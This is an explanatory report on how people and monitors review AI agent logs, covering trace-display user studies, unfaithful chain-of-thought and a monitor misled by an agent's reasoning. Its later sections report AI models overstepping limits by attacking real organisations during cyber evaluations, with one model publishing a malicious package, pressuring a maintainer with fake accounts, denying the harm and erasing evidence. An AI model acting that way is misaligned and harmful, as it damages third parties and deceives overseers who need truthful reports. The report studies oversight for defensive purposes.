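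Zooming in can recover some of the detail. AgentLens divided 4,000 moments of that morning into five activities, then applied the same method to one of them, "dedicated writing", and got five smaller activities, such as gathering ideas and brainstorming. A reviewer who keeps zooming in might reach the odd step, but the label "dedicated writing" gives them no reason to zoom in there.

AgentLens also shows what may have caused an action. It uses links recorded in the log where they exist, and otherwise looks for earlier operations with similar wording. It draws an orange line between the action and any operation above a set level of similarity. This can save a lot of searching, but similar wording doesn't prove a cause. Two agents may mention the same party without either having heard about it from the other, and a real cause may be worded quite differently.

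Lu and colleagues compared AgentLens with a replay of the town and a full text log in a study of 14 people from a local university. On six short tasks, such as working out why an agent had done something, AgentLens reduced the average time by 33% to 78%. More than 42% of participants failed the hardest task when they used the replay and text log.

Another task asked participants to find and explain unexpected behaviour. When they used the replay and log, they thought everything the agents did looked logical. With AgentLens, one participant noticed an agent that had stayed in its room all day and traced this to its morning plan. Another noticed an agent that could apparently see through a wall. The researchers had not planted any faults, so nobody knows how many oddities the participants missed. The agent that stayed in its room was also doing something unusual rather than unauthorised.

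### What highlighting can and cannot do

AgentTrace's timeline groups operations too, under titles such as "install dependencies". To keep the important ones visible, it highlights risky actions, such as writing outside the project folder or installing software for the whole computer, and lists lasting changes separately. This would work well for the forwarding rule if somebody had listed mailbox rules as risky, but it would not help with the miscopied amount, because using a calculator is not risky in itself.

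Agent ATO's colours depend on a list of tools and commands that Kawamoto and colleagues drew up after looking at several runs and describe as incomplete. The list covers coding, so a tool that creates mailbox rules would match nothing and stay grey in all four coloured rows. Grey would then mean both "not relevant to this row" and "not recognised", even though an unrecognised action may be the one most worth opening. A separate colour for unrecognised actions would be easy to add.

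Adding more highlighting rules catches more kinds of fault, but it also colours more harmless actions. Suppose a coding agent edits files in 60 of its 200 steps and deletes the only copy of a file in another. If every file change is red, the deletion is one of 61 red marks. Reviewers may also assume that a step without a highlight is safe.

A reasonable compromise would be to group routine steps but always show deletions, messages to other people, changes to permissions and anything the software doesn't recognise. Each group's title could also list its contents, so that the manager would see "Email accountant (1 search, 1 message sent, 1 mailbox rule created)". That title is only slightly longer than the one in the closed tree, and it makes the forwarding rule visible again.

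To reveal the miscopied amount, the display would have to show the invoice and the calculator entry side by side, which requires knowing that the two numbers should match. The tax decision is even harder to reveal, because software could highlight it only if somebody had already asked whether the total should include tax.

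## Do better displays help people find errors?

People often prefer a redesigned trace to a raw log, but only a few experiments have measured whether it helps them find more errors, and the results conflict. In one, reviewers with a new display caught no more wrong answers than before and were more confident about the ones they missed. In another, a tree of the agent's actions raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 76% to 95%.

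### Three shorter displays

After seeing people miss errors in Magentic-UI's long trace, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for their second study:

- **Flowchart.** Boxes show the main actions and arrows show their order. A frame around several boxes marks a repeated job, such as looking up reviews of six hikes.
- **Citation.** A short text explains the answer and how the agent reached it. Clicking an underlined phrase opens the screenshots that support it.
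- **Specification.** A checklist gives the requirements that the answer has to meet, and a second list gives the assumptions that the agent made.

The researchers made all three displays by hand from real runs of an agent that used GPT-4o. Each display linked to screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and the full trace was available beside it.

Twelve employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, tried the displays. They imagined that they had asked the agent a question and come back after it had finished. They then said whether its answer was correct, or that they had too little information to tell.

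| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

People did best with the specification. They also accepted every correct answer they saw with it, so it didn't just make them suspicious of everything. But each display came with its own three questions, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. It was also only six judgements ahead of the flowchart.

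Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. That extra reading may account for some of the specification's success and help explain why participants took longest with it. The scores also depend partly on the researchers' judgement. They realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a fair answer to some questions, and decided which ones before they analysed the results.

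On average, participants liked the specification most and the full trace least, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first. How much people like a display is therefore a poor guide to whether they would use it to check something important.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

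A sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. To compare aquarium tickets with annual passes, an agent should look up both prices, multiply and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. Thinking about the process does help when a step is missing. One question required the agent to check whether the author of a review had a child, and one participant caught an error because the agent never did.

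Evidence on the screen also reassured people, although a genuine, highlighted screenshot may not prove the claim it is meant to support. Four participants accepted wrong answers because the display showed support for them, and some did not open every screenshot behind a claim.

In the invoice run, a flowchart would probably show the agent reading invoices, adding them up and emailing the accountant, which is what the manager wanted. A specification could be better at showing the tax decision, because "amounts include tax" belongs in its list of assumptions. But it could easily omit the forwarding rule, which is neither a requirement of the task nor an assumption behind the total.

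### The controlled test

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared Magentic-UI's original trace with a version that added a specification. Each requirement in the specification had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the matching text and screenshot.

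The 12 participants were new to the research. Each judged eight answers from an agent that used GPT-5, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the displays. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the original trace. But according to counts calculated from the published averages, they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. The whole difference comes from two correct answers that they rejected with the original trace.

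| Measure | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error (of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

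Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the effects as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

- **Accuracy:** 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The new display could have done anything from moderate harm to a great deal of good.
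- **Time to find an error:** −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12). Participants were probably faster, but the interval includes no difference at all.
- **Confidence in missed errors:** 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88). The interval only just excludes zero, and it rests on 11 misses with each display.

If the last effect is real, the new display makes low confidence less useful as a warning of errors. People who accepted an answer using the original trace were much more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a low rating was a good reason to check again. The two ratings were almost the same with the new display.

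The green check marks may partly explain this. The lists followed the agent's trace, so the agent's false claims got check marks too. A row of check marks looks like the result of an inspection, but nobody had checked the claims. One participant distrusted the marks for this reason, saying "It just seems like it's 100% confident". The study did not test the same display without the marks, so their effect is unknown.

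Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic. Nine of the 12 did this, and they sometimes missed an error elsewhere. One participant said they could confirm individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

The new display may be better than these results suggest. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference between the displays. Six also found the new display hard to learn, and they had only four answers to practise on. In everyday use, however, people rarely redo an agent's work, so they might rely more on the check marks.

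### A tree with red error nodes

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for VibeTrace, a display for the coding agent OpenCode. VibeTrace divides a run into cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. Each card shows a tree of actions, from the user's request to the outcome. Each action is a node whose icon shows the type of action, whose size shows how long it took, and whose opacity shows how many tokens it used. Failed actions are red. Users can click a node to open the matching entry in the conversation, or start a new branch from an earlier node with different instructions.

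Twenty people with experience of coding agents read ten excerpts from real runs and answered one multiple-choice question about each. Each question was about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each participant saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five in OpenCode's ordinary terminal log, and the researchers swapped the two sets for half the participants.

Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log. They averaged 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant, but each person answered five questions per display, so the gain in accuracy was about one more correct answer per person.

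This is good evidence that VibeTrace is better than a terminal log for diagnosing a known failure. It is much weaker evidence that VibeTrace helps people detect unexpected activity, and two cases from a separate trial with expert users show why. In the first, a user saw three red nodes in a run that had failed to produce a web page. One marked a temporary limit on web searches, which had done no harm. The other two marked an overlong command and a call to a tool the agent could not use, and these two errors explained the missing page.

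In the second case, the agent was building a meal-suggestion app and chose its colours and visual style without asking. The user noticed only when they saw the finished app. The tree hadn't revealed the choice, but it helped the user correct it by returning to the point before the agent had started building. The forwarding rule in the invoice run would be just as easy to overlook, because the mail system accepted it and its node would not be red.

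### A debugger for agents

*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger for coding agents on 12 students and doctoral candidates in computer science. Six used the debugger, which shows the run as a conversation with one-sentence summaries and displays the code changes after each action. The other six read the agents' console output and log files.

In one task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which the agent got stuck in a loop. The debugger hardly helped, with a median score of 67% against 64% for the logs. In two other tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's own program that had made a run fail. Here the debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the log group in 2 of 12. (The researchers excluded one debugger user who already knew the agents in these tasks.)

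The paper reports a statistically significant difference for each bug. That seems too strong, because in each case three of five people succeeded in one group and one of six in the other. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unlikely about one time in four.

One bug stopped an agent's file edit from reaching the code, although the tool reported success. Anyone who trusted the log would have thought the edit had worked. The debugger recorded the state of the code separately, so its users could see that nothing had changed. The check marks in the Magentic-UI study could not reveal this kind of silent defect because they repeated what was in the trace.

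Two recent evaluations did not measure how many faults people found. For *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts checked whether a graph of a scientific agent's run was accurate and rated how easy it was to follow. For *TraceView* (2026), five researchers answered a survey about whether a display of program-repair runs was clear and useful. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use computers, in which the supervision method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

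### Better questions with the same display

Another way to improve a review is to change how the reviewer uses the display. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, using a method based on the US Army's after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen, what happened and why.

Their agent played a strategy game and chose each move by predicting what would happen next. The display showed some of these predictions as a tree, with the chance of winning after each possible move. Ten of the predictions contained bugs. In one, the agent predicted two new troops of a certain type, although the player's only suitable building could make just one per round.

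All 65 participants knew this sort of game and saw the same tree. The researchers told them that the agent would lose and asked them to find problems. The 32 people in the control group described what the agent had done and then searched the tree however they liked. The 33 in the structured group also had to say why the agent had done it and what they would change. They then searched the tree one row at a time and could label the problems they found.

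| Measure | Control group | Structured group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs (precision) | 12% | 18% |

Precision rose, whereas it would probably have fallen if the questions had merely made people report everything. The structured group was also more likely to find each of the ten bugs. Khanna and colleagues say that participants in this group were almost six times as likely to find a given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of bugs they found was about three times as large.

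Even so, they missed more than three quarters of the bugs, although the researchers had exaggerated some that were originally too subtle to notice. They also submitted many more reports that didn't identify a real bug, because they submitted many more reports overall. And they spent longer on the task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of extra time.

The method still addresses a weakness that Dissanayake and colleagues found in their programming experiment, where more than half of the failures came from checks that were too general. It is harder to answer "What would you change?" without looking closely than to answer "Is this correct?" A reviewer of an agent's log might use a similar list of questions, covering which files and accounts the task required, which ones the agent changed, and what it decided without being told. None of these studies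 tested such a list on ordinary users' agents.

### Why the results differ

Participants' tasks differed considerably between experiments. The table includes Peng and Li's test of AgentTrace, the display that lists what an agent touched and what it left behind.

| Experiment | Participants' task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Decide whether an answer is correct | Full Magentic-UI trace | 77% against 73% |
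| Yan and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions about a run | Terminal log | 95% against 76% |
| *AgentStepper*, comprehension | Answer 14 questions about a run | Raw logs | 67% against 64% |
| *AgentStepper*, bugs | Find a bug that made a run fail | Raw logs | 6 of 10 against 2 of 12 |
| Peng and Li | Find risky actions in a finished task | Summary and simplified log | 3.8 of 5 against 2.1 of 5 |
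| Khanna and colleagues | Find problems in an agent's predictions | Same display without the structured questions | 23% against 8% |

Chance explains part of the difference between the studies' results, since all the groups were small. The third Magentic-UI study could easily have missed a real improvement. Assuming its judgements were independent, the difference in wrong answers caught could be anything from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. But VibeTrace's improvement in accuracy was a Hedges' *g* of about 1.2, above the top of the Magentic-UI interval for accuracy, so other causes are worth looking for.

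A reviewer who is asked "What caused this error?" learns that there is an error and often roughly what it looks like. Participants in the Magentic-UI study had to decide whether there was one. This probably explains some of the difference, because a tree can speed up the search for an error only after the reviewer has decided to look for one. But such hints aren't enough to produce a large gain. The 14 questions in the AgentStepper study directed participants to particular parts of the run, and the debugger barely improved their answers. Khanna's participants knew that the agent had problems and still missed most of them.

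A red node draws attention to a failed action, but an invented ticket price or an unwanted colour scheme produces no red node. This fits both VibeTrace and the Magentic-UI study. It also fits what one person told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview, which was that they rarely looked at what the agent was doing unless something had visibly failed. The exception is the edit that never reached the code, which was visible in the debugger even though the log gave no sign of it. A display therefore helps when it makes the fault visible to the reviewer, and software can do this more easily for a failed command or a missing edit than for a bad assumption.

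A clearer layout should help people more with understanding what an agent did than with judging whether its result is right. The trace shows what the agent did next, but judging a ticket price may require looking it up elsewhere. The AgentStepper results don't fit this explanation well, because the debugger helped little with comprehension and apparently more with finding bugs. The study's comprehension questions may have been easy enough to answer by searching the logs for a word, such as a package name.

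One of the better explanations for the mixed results is that some displays were compared with weaker baselines. The improvements in AgentTrace, VibeTrace and the AgentStepper bug tasks all came from comparisons with raw or simplified logs. The original Magentic-UI trace already had summaries, screenshots and links between them, so the new display had less room to improve on it. The 95% and 77% can't be compared with each other because they come from different tasks and different displays.

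Every team in the table tested a display or method it had helped develop, including the team whose display failed to improve accuracy, so this alone can't explain why the results conflict. But designers also choose the faults and questions, and these can unintentionally favor their tool. Yan and colleagues wrote a question for each of their ten excerpts, and Peng and Li planted mostly the kinds of change that AgentTrace highlights. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took their tasks from an existing test of web agents and used errors the agent had made on its own, so the tasks and errors were less likely to favor their tool.

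Across these studies, a display probably helps when it puts direct evidence of the fault where the reviewer will look, and when the alternative is a log where that evidence is hard to find. For example, a red node shows that a command failed, and a list of lasting changes shows a new forwarding rule. A checklist that copies the agent's claims provides no such evidence, however tidy it is. This is a judgement based on studies that differ in many ways at once, and one good experiment could overturn it.

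Researchers could repeat the VibeTrace study with two small changes. One is to turn the red nodes grey for half the participants, which would show how much of the improvement came from the colour and how much from the tree. The other is to show some participants complete runs and ask only "Would you accept this work?", without mentioning an error.

### An experiment that would settle it

A test of whether displays reveal unexpected activity in ordinary use would need more realistic conditions. It should use real runs of at least a hundred steps, most of which should have no faults. The faulty runs should contain silent defects that agents produced on their own, including wrong results, actions outside the task, skipped steps and unstated assumptions. Several experts who will not take part in the reviews should agree on the faults beforehand.

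Reviewers would see the instruction and the trace, then decide whether to accept the run. If they rejected it, they would mark the step they thought was wrong or describe what was missing. This would keep them from getting credit for rejecting a faulty run because of a harmless step. Nobody would tell them how many runs were faulty or give them feedback during the review.

Three displays would be enough to separate layout from information:

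1. A chronological list of the ordinary log.
2. The same list with extra evidence, such as changes to files and settings that the software had recorded independently.
3. A visual display with exactly the same extra evidence.

Any improvement from the first display to the second would be due to the extra evidence, and any improvement from the second to the third would be due to the drawing itself. Software should generate all three, because displays that researchers make by hand may be better than a product could offer. People who did not design any of the displays should run the experiment and publish their analysis plan in advance.

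Suppose each reviewer sees 50 runs, of which one is faulty, and the faulty one comes late enough that the reviewer has got used to sound runs. The experiment would need about 97 reviewers per display, or 291 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of faults caught, at the usual 5% significance level. At four minutes per run, roughly what people took in the third Magentic-UI study, each reviewer would work for 3 hours and 20 minutes. With longer runs, the work would have to be spread over several days.

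That is a large study, but a smaller one could easily produce misleading results about rare faults. Adding more faulty runs would save money but bring back the problem that people search harder when faults are common.

False alarms would matter as much as hits. With 97 reviewers, each display would produce 4,753 judgements of sound runs. Two displays might each help reviewers catch 60% of the faults, or about 58 hits. But if reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of sound runs with one display and 10% with the other, they would raise about 95 false alarms with the first and 475 with the second. A user might keep investigating warnings raised with the first display but soon learn to ignore those raised with the second.

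## Can reviewers rely on the agent's own account of what it did?

The green check marks in the third Magentic-UI study reflected the agent's own claims. Many traces consist largely of such claims, in the form of reasoning text, step summaries and a final report. Any of these can differ from the recorded actions.

The model writes its reasoning text, or chain of thought, just before a tool call. The reasoning influences the call, but the two don't have to match. An agent can write that it will open all five invoices and then open only four. It can also leave out the factor that decided its choice.

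A step summary describes an action in a line or two, such as "Emailed the accountant". Depending on the product, the agent writes it, another model writes it from the log, or a fixed rule fills in a template. A model that works from the agent's text can repeat the agent's mistakes. The Magentic-UI participant who believed the log when it listed three items in a cart that held two had trusted a summary like this. Agents also work from summaries, because the software often replaces older steps with one when a run grows too long for the model to read at once.

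When the model stops acting, it writes a final report that answers the user's request. The report focuses on that request, so it can leave out a side effect, such as the forwarding rule, even if every sentence in it is true. Some reports are also wrong, and misreported work was one of the most common complaints in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

### What the account adds

A recorded action rarely shows why the agent took it. Suppose that before the agent created the forwarding rule, its reasoning read, "The third invoice asks me to forward all mail to this address." Then somebody has planted an instruction in an invoice, and the manager should find out who sent it. If the reasoning read, "The accountant may reply while the manager is away," the agent was trying to help, but nobody had authorised the rule. The manager would delete the rule in both cases, but the next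 steps would differ.

Professional investigators also start with the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines break-ins by the company's own Claude models. The investigators mainly read the models' actions together with their reasoning, and they also asked the models follow-up questions. They trusted the reasoning and answers more than their newer techniques because researchers have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence.

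### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they often plant one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical test. After a model answers a multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one of the other options at random and ask the question again, this time preceded by a claim that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to it, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

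Reviewers can't fully rely on an agent's own account, because it often omits information that influenced the agent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint in as few as 25% of the cases where they used them. Some newer models acknowledge hints much more often in their reasoning, but not in their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found the widest gaps between reasoning and answers in three models.

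| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A reviewer who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of the evidence about the hint. But a short answer to a quiz question isn't normally expected to list what influenced it, so these figures don't show that agents' final reports leave out as much.

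The measurements are also rough. The percentages in the table come from keyword searches, and *Lie to Me* treats them as a guide to the direction and size of the gap rather than as exact rates. The paper's overall faithfulness score was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model did the grading and 82.6% when a combination of keyword rules and another model did.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation may leave something out and still be right about the rest. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, although the paper's tests used only small and medium models. The argument is less useful to a reviewer, who may need to know what was left out. For example, an agent could accurately describe how it added up the invoices but never mention why it included tax.

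A model may also write its reasons after it has settled on an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that probed models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

### Anthropic's July diagnosis

Answering quiz questions is very different from working for hours as an agent. The best-documented case of misleading reasoning in a long run comes from a review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

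Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest to complete its exercise. It found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name. To register, it looked for an email provider, a phone number and cryptocurrency to pay for the number, and it eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, a security firm's scanner, leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's database.

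Early in the run, the model wrote that the registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be a real attack. One action later, it concluded that the internet was probably a simulation. When the security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. The company criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone and noted that Claude Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. But its main explanation was that the models had believed the systems were part of a simulation, and the evidence for this was largely what the models themselves had written.

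The LessWrong forum post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that nobody can reliably determine what a model believes. It asked whether Anthropic had tried inserting a thought such as "Wait, this looks like the real world" to see if the attack stopped.

### Resampling from the log

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Besides the misconfiguration, it now blamed both the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

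The researchers got some of the new evidence by showing each tool result in the Mythos 5 log, on its own, to a separate copy of the model and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had asked the model this question during the run and its instructions had ruled out internet access. Still, the copies' answers show that the model could recognise the evidence.

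A more direct test is resampling, which replays part of a run to see what would have changed the model's behaviour:

1. Choose a point in the log just before the action in question.
2. Keep everything up to that point, but change one thing, such as adding a certificate that shows the server is real. Keep an unedited copy for comparison.
3. Have the model continue from each version many times, because it may do something different each time. If a continuation lasts several steps, another model invents the tool results.
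4. Have a language model judge whether each continuation contains the action.
5. Compare how often the action occurs with and without the change.

The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package. When they added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. If its stated belief in a simulation had been driving the action, it should have gone ahead less often when the signs were added.

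However, when the researchers inserted a line stating that the server was a live host on the public internet, rather than that it might be real, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The stated belief was therefore somewhat connected to the model's behaviour, but it explained much less than Anthropic had assumed in July.

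The same method gave different results for the other two models.

| Model | What its reasoning claimed | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is a simulation | Signs of a real system | Went ahead in about 45% of replays, as before |
| Internal research model | Its targets belong to the exercise | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real | Stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
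| Opus 4.7 | The target is real but part of the exercise | A notice on the target that access is not permitted | Acted on the target in 23% of replays, down from 69% |

Opus 4.7's written account fits its behaviour fairly well. Its behaviour hardly changed when it had more evidence that the company was real, but did change when it had evidence that it lacked permission. This is what one would expect if it had assumed it was allowed to target the company.

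Replays of the internal model's run corrected another part of the July diagnosis. The model had stopped when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign about its newer models. In unedited replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Because a log records only one outcome, the original stop may have been luck.

Resampling has weaknesses because the edited evidence may look artificial, and the model's bad behaviour earlier in the log may push the model to continue. In another test, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

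The researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers that represent what it is processing. One tool turns these numbers into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool's description indicated that something was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the descriptions can include made-up content.

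The reasoning might have misled an automated reviewer too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the chain of thought along with the actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

### What Anthropic did not conclude

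Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. It found that the models kept to their assigned tasks and never tried to hide evidence of their actions. A wider scan of 481 million logs found no other incident as severe. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

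The researchers relied on language models as graders for much of the analysis and could not check every judgement by hand. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has arranged an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The finding about concealment covers only the incidents in that assessment. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

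The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that when a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove the evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake.

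AISI's security monitoring, not the agent's account, alerted staff that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed the agent's activity and quickly found the malicious code.

### Checking claims against effects

Reviewers should check what the agent claims to have done against recorded effects, and treat its explanations as further claims. In the invoice run, the agent's final report, "I have totalled the March invoices and emailed the figure to your accountant", takes a few seconds to read, but checking it takes seven comparisons. The manager has to compare the list of files with the files opened, four invoice amounts with the calculator entries, the address with the accountant's, and the emailed figure with the calculated total. These comparisons would expose both the skipped invoice and the miscopied amount.

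Checking the agent's claims would not lead the manager to the forwarding rule, because the agent made no claim about it. The manager also has to list everything the agent changed and ask which part of the instruction called for each change. The agent may mention its tax decision only in its reasoning, so a reviewer who ignored the reasoning would miss a useful clue.

Reading the agent's actions before its reasoning may help reviewers. The monitor did better without Mythos 5's explanations, and Anthropic's July diagnosis suggests that explanations can sway experts as well. But none of these studies tested whether the order matters for people.

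An agent's answers about its own behaviour are further claims, and they depend on how the question is worded. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that the authorisation did not cover this. "Which instruction told you to do this?" is therefore a better question than "Was this allowed?" Mythos 5 was less forthcoming. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

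Even an honest answer may not predict what the agent will do next. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports AISI's finding that the model often acknowledged that it would cause harm and then continued. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes replays in which Anthropic edited the agent's notes to warn that it could harm real people. Adding the warning before the attack began cut the share of replays in which the agent attacked from 83% to 13%. After the attack had begun, even explicit proof that the developers were real made it stop in only 5% of replays.

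Comparing the agent's claims with the effects of its actions is more useful for establishing what happened than why. Anthropic knew by July that the package had reached real systems, so this comparison would not have corrected its diagnosis. Resampling did correct it, but that requires the full log, access to the same model and many replays. An ordinary user has none of these and is better off leaving the motive open. The manager can remove the forwarding rule and restrict the agent's access to the mailbox without knowing why the agent created the rule.

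A reviewer can manage seven comparisons for a ten-step run, but the Mythos 5 log contains nearly 1,900 actions. For long runs, a reviewer could check only the riskiest actions this way and accept some chance of missing a wrong figure elsewhere.

### When the recorded effects are incomplete

Reviewers can't check some claims against a recorded effect, because the log omits a tool's arguments or leaves out the tool altogether. A record can also be just another claim by the agent. If the agent writes "all tests passed" in a file, the log proves only that it wrote those words, and reviewers need the test output as evidence that the tests passed. As the AISI incident shows, an agent with enough access can also alter a record, so the log should be stored where the agent can't change it.

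The most serious effects may occur on somebody else's computer. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from the log alone that the internal research model had done any harm during its run, so the model's remark that it had reached a real company was valuable. Such an admission is worth investigating even when the log shows nothing wrong. Reviewers still need evidence from the log before they accept an agent's assurance that it did no harm.

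## How are logs reviewed when there are too many to read?

Checking an agent's claims against the recorded effects is slow. At 30 seconds for each action and its result, a reviewer would need almost 16 hours to read the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 log that Anthropic published. The table uses the same rate for 1,000 runs of that length, and four minutes per run for shorter runs, which is roughly how long people took in the third Magentic-UI study. It counts a working year as 1,600 hours.

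| Logs | Reading time |
|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,881 actions | 16 hours |
| 1,000 runs of that length | 15,700 hours (about 10 working years) |
| 1,000 short runs | 67 hours (under two working weeks) |
| 141,006 short runs | 9,400 hours (about 6 working years) |
| 481 million short runs | 32 million hours (about 20,000 working years) |

The last two rows use the numbers of logs that Anthropic searched in 2026. Many of those logs would take far longer than four minutes to read, so the real totals would be higher. A small firm could just manage to read 1,000 short runs, but anyone with more or longer logs needs software to choose which ones people read.

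### Why people have to check the flags

A monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that reads logs and flags suspicious ones. When faults are rare, most of its flags can be wrong, just as a person's can. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a fault, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It then flags 9 faulty runs and about 49 runs without a fault, so anyone who acted on every flag without checking would wrongly blame the agent about five times out of six.

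That monitor is also more accurate than the models in the TRAVERSE tests. A monitor with GPT-5.5's error rates on TRAVERSE's software runs would flag more than 550 of the 1,000 runs and still miss about two of the faulty ones.

Even 58 flagged runs can be too many to read in full. If each were as long as the Mythos 5 run, reading them all would take more than 900 hours. If each flag instead pointed to the 20 actions that matter, and the reviewer spent 30 seconds on each action, the review would take less than 10 hours. Most of the time saved therefore comes from pointing to the right part of the log, which models often fail to do.

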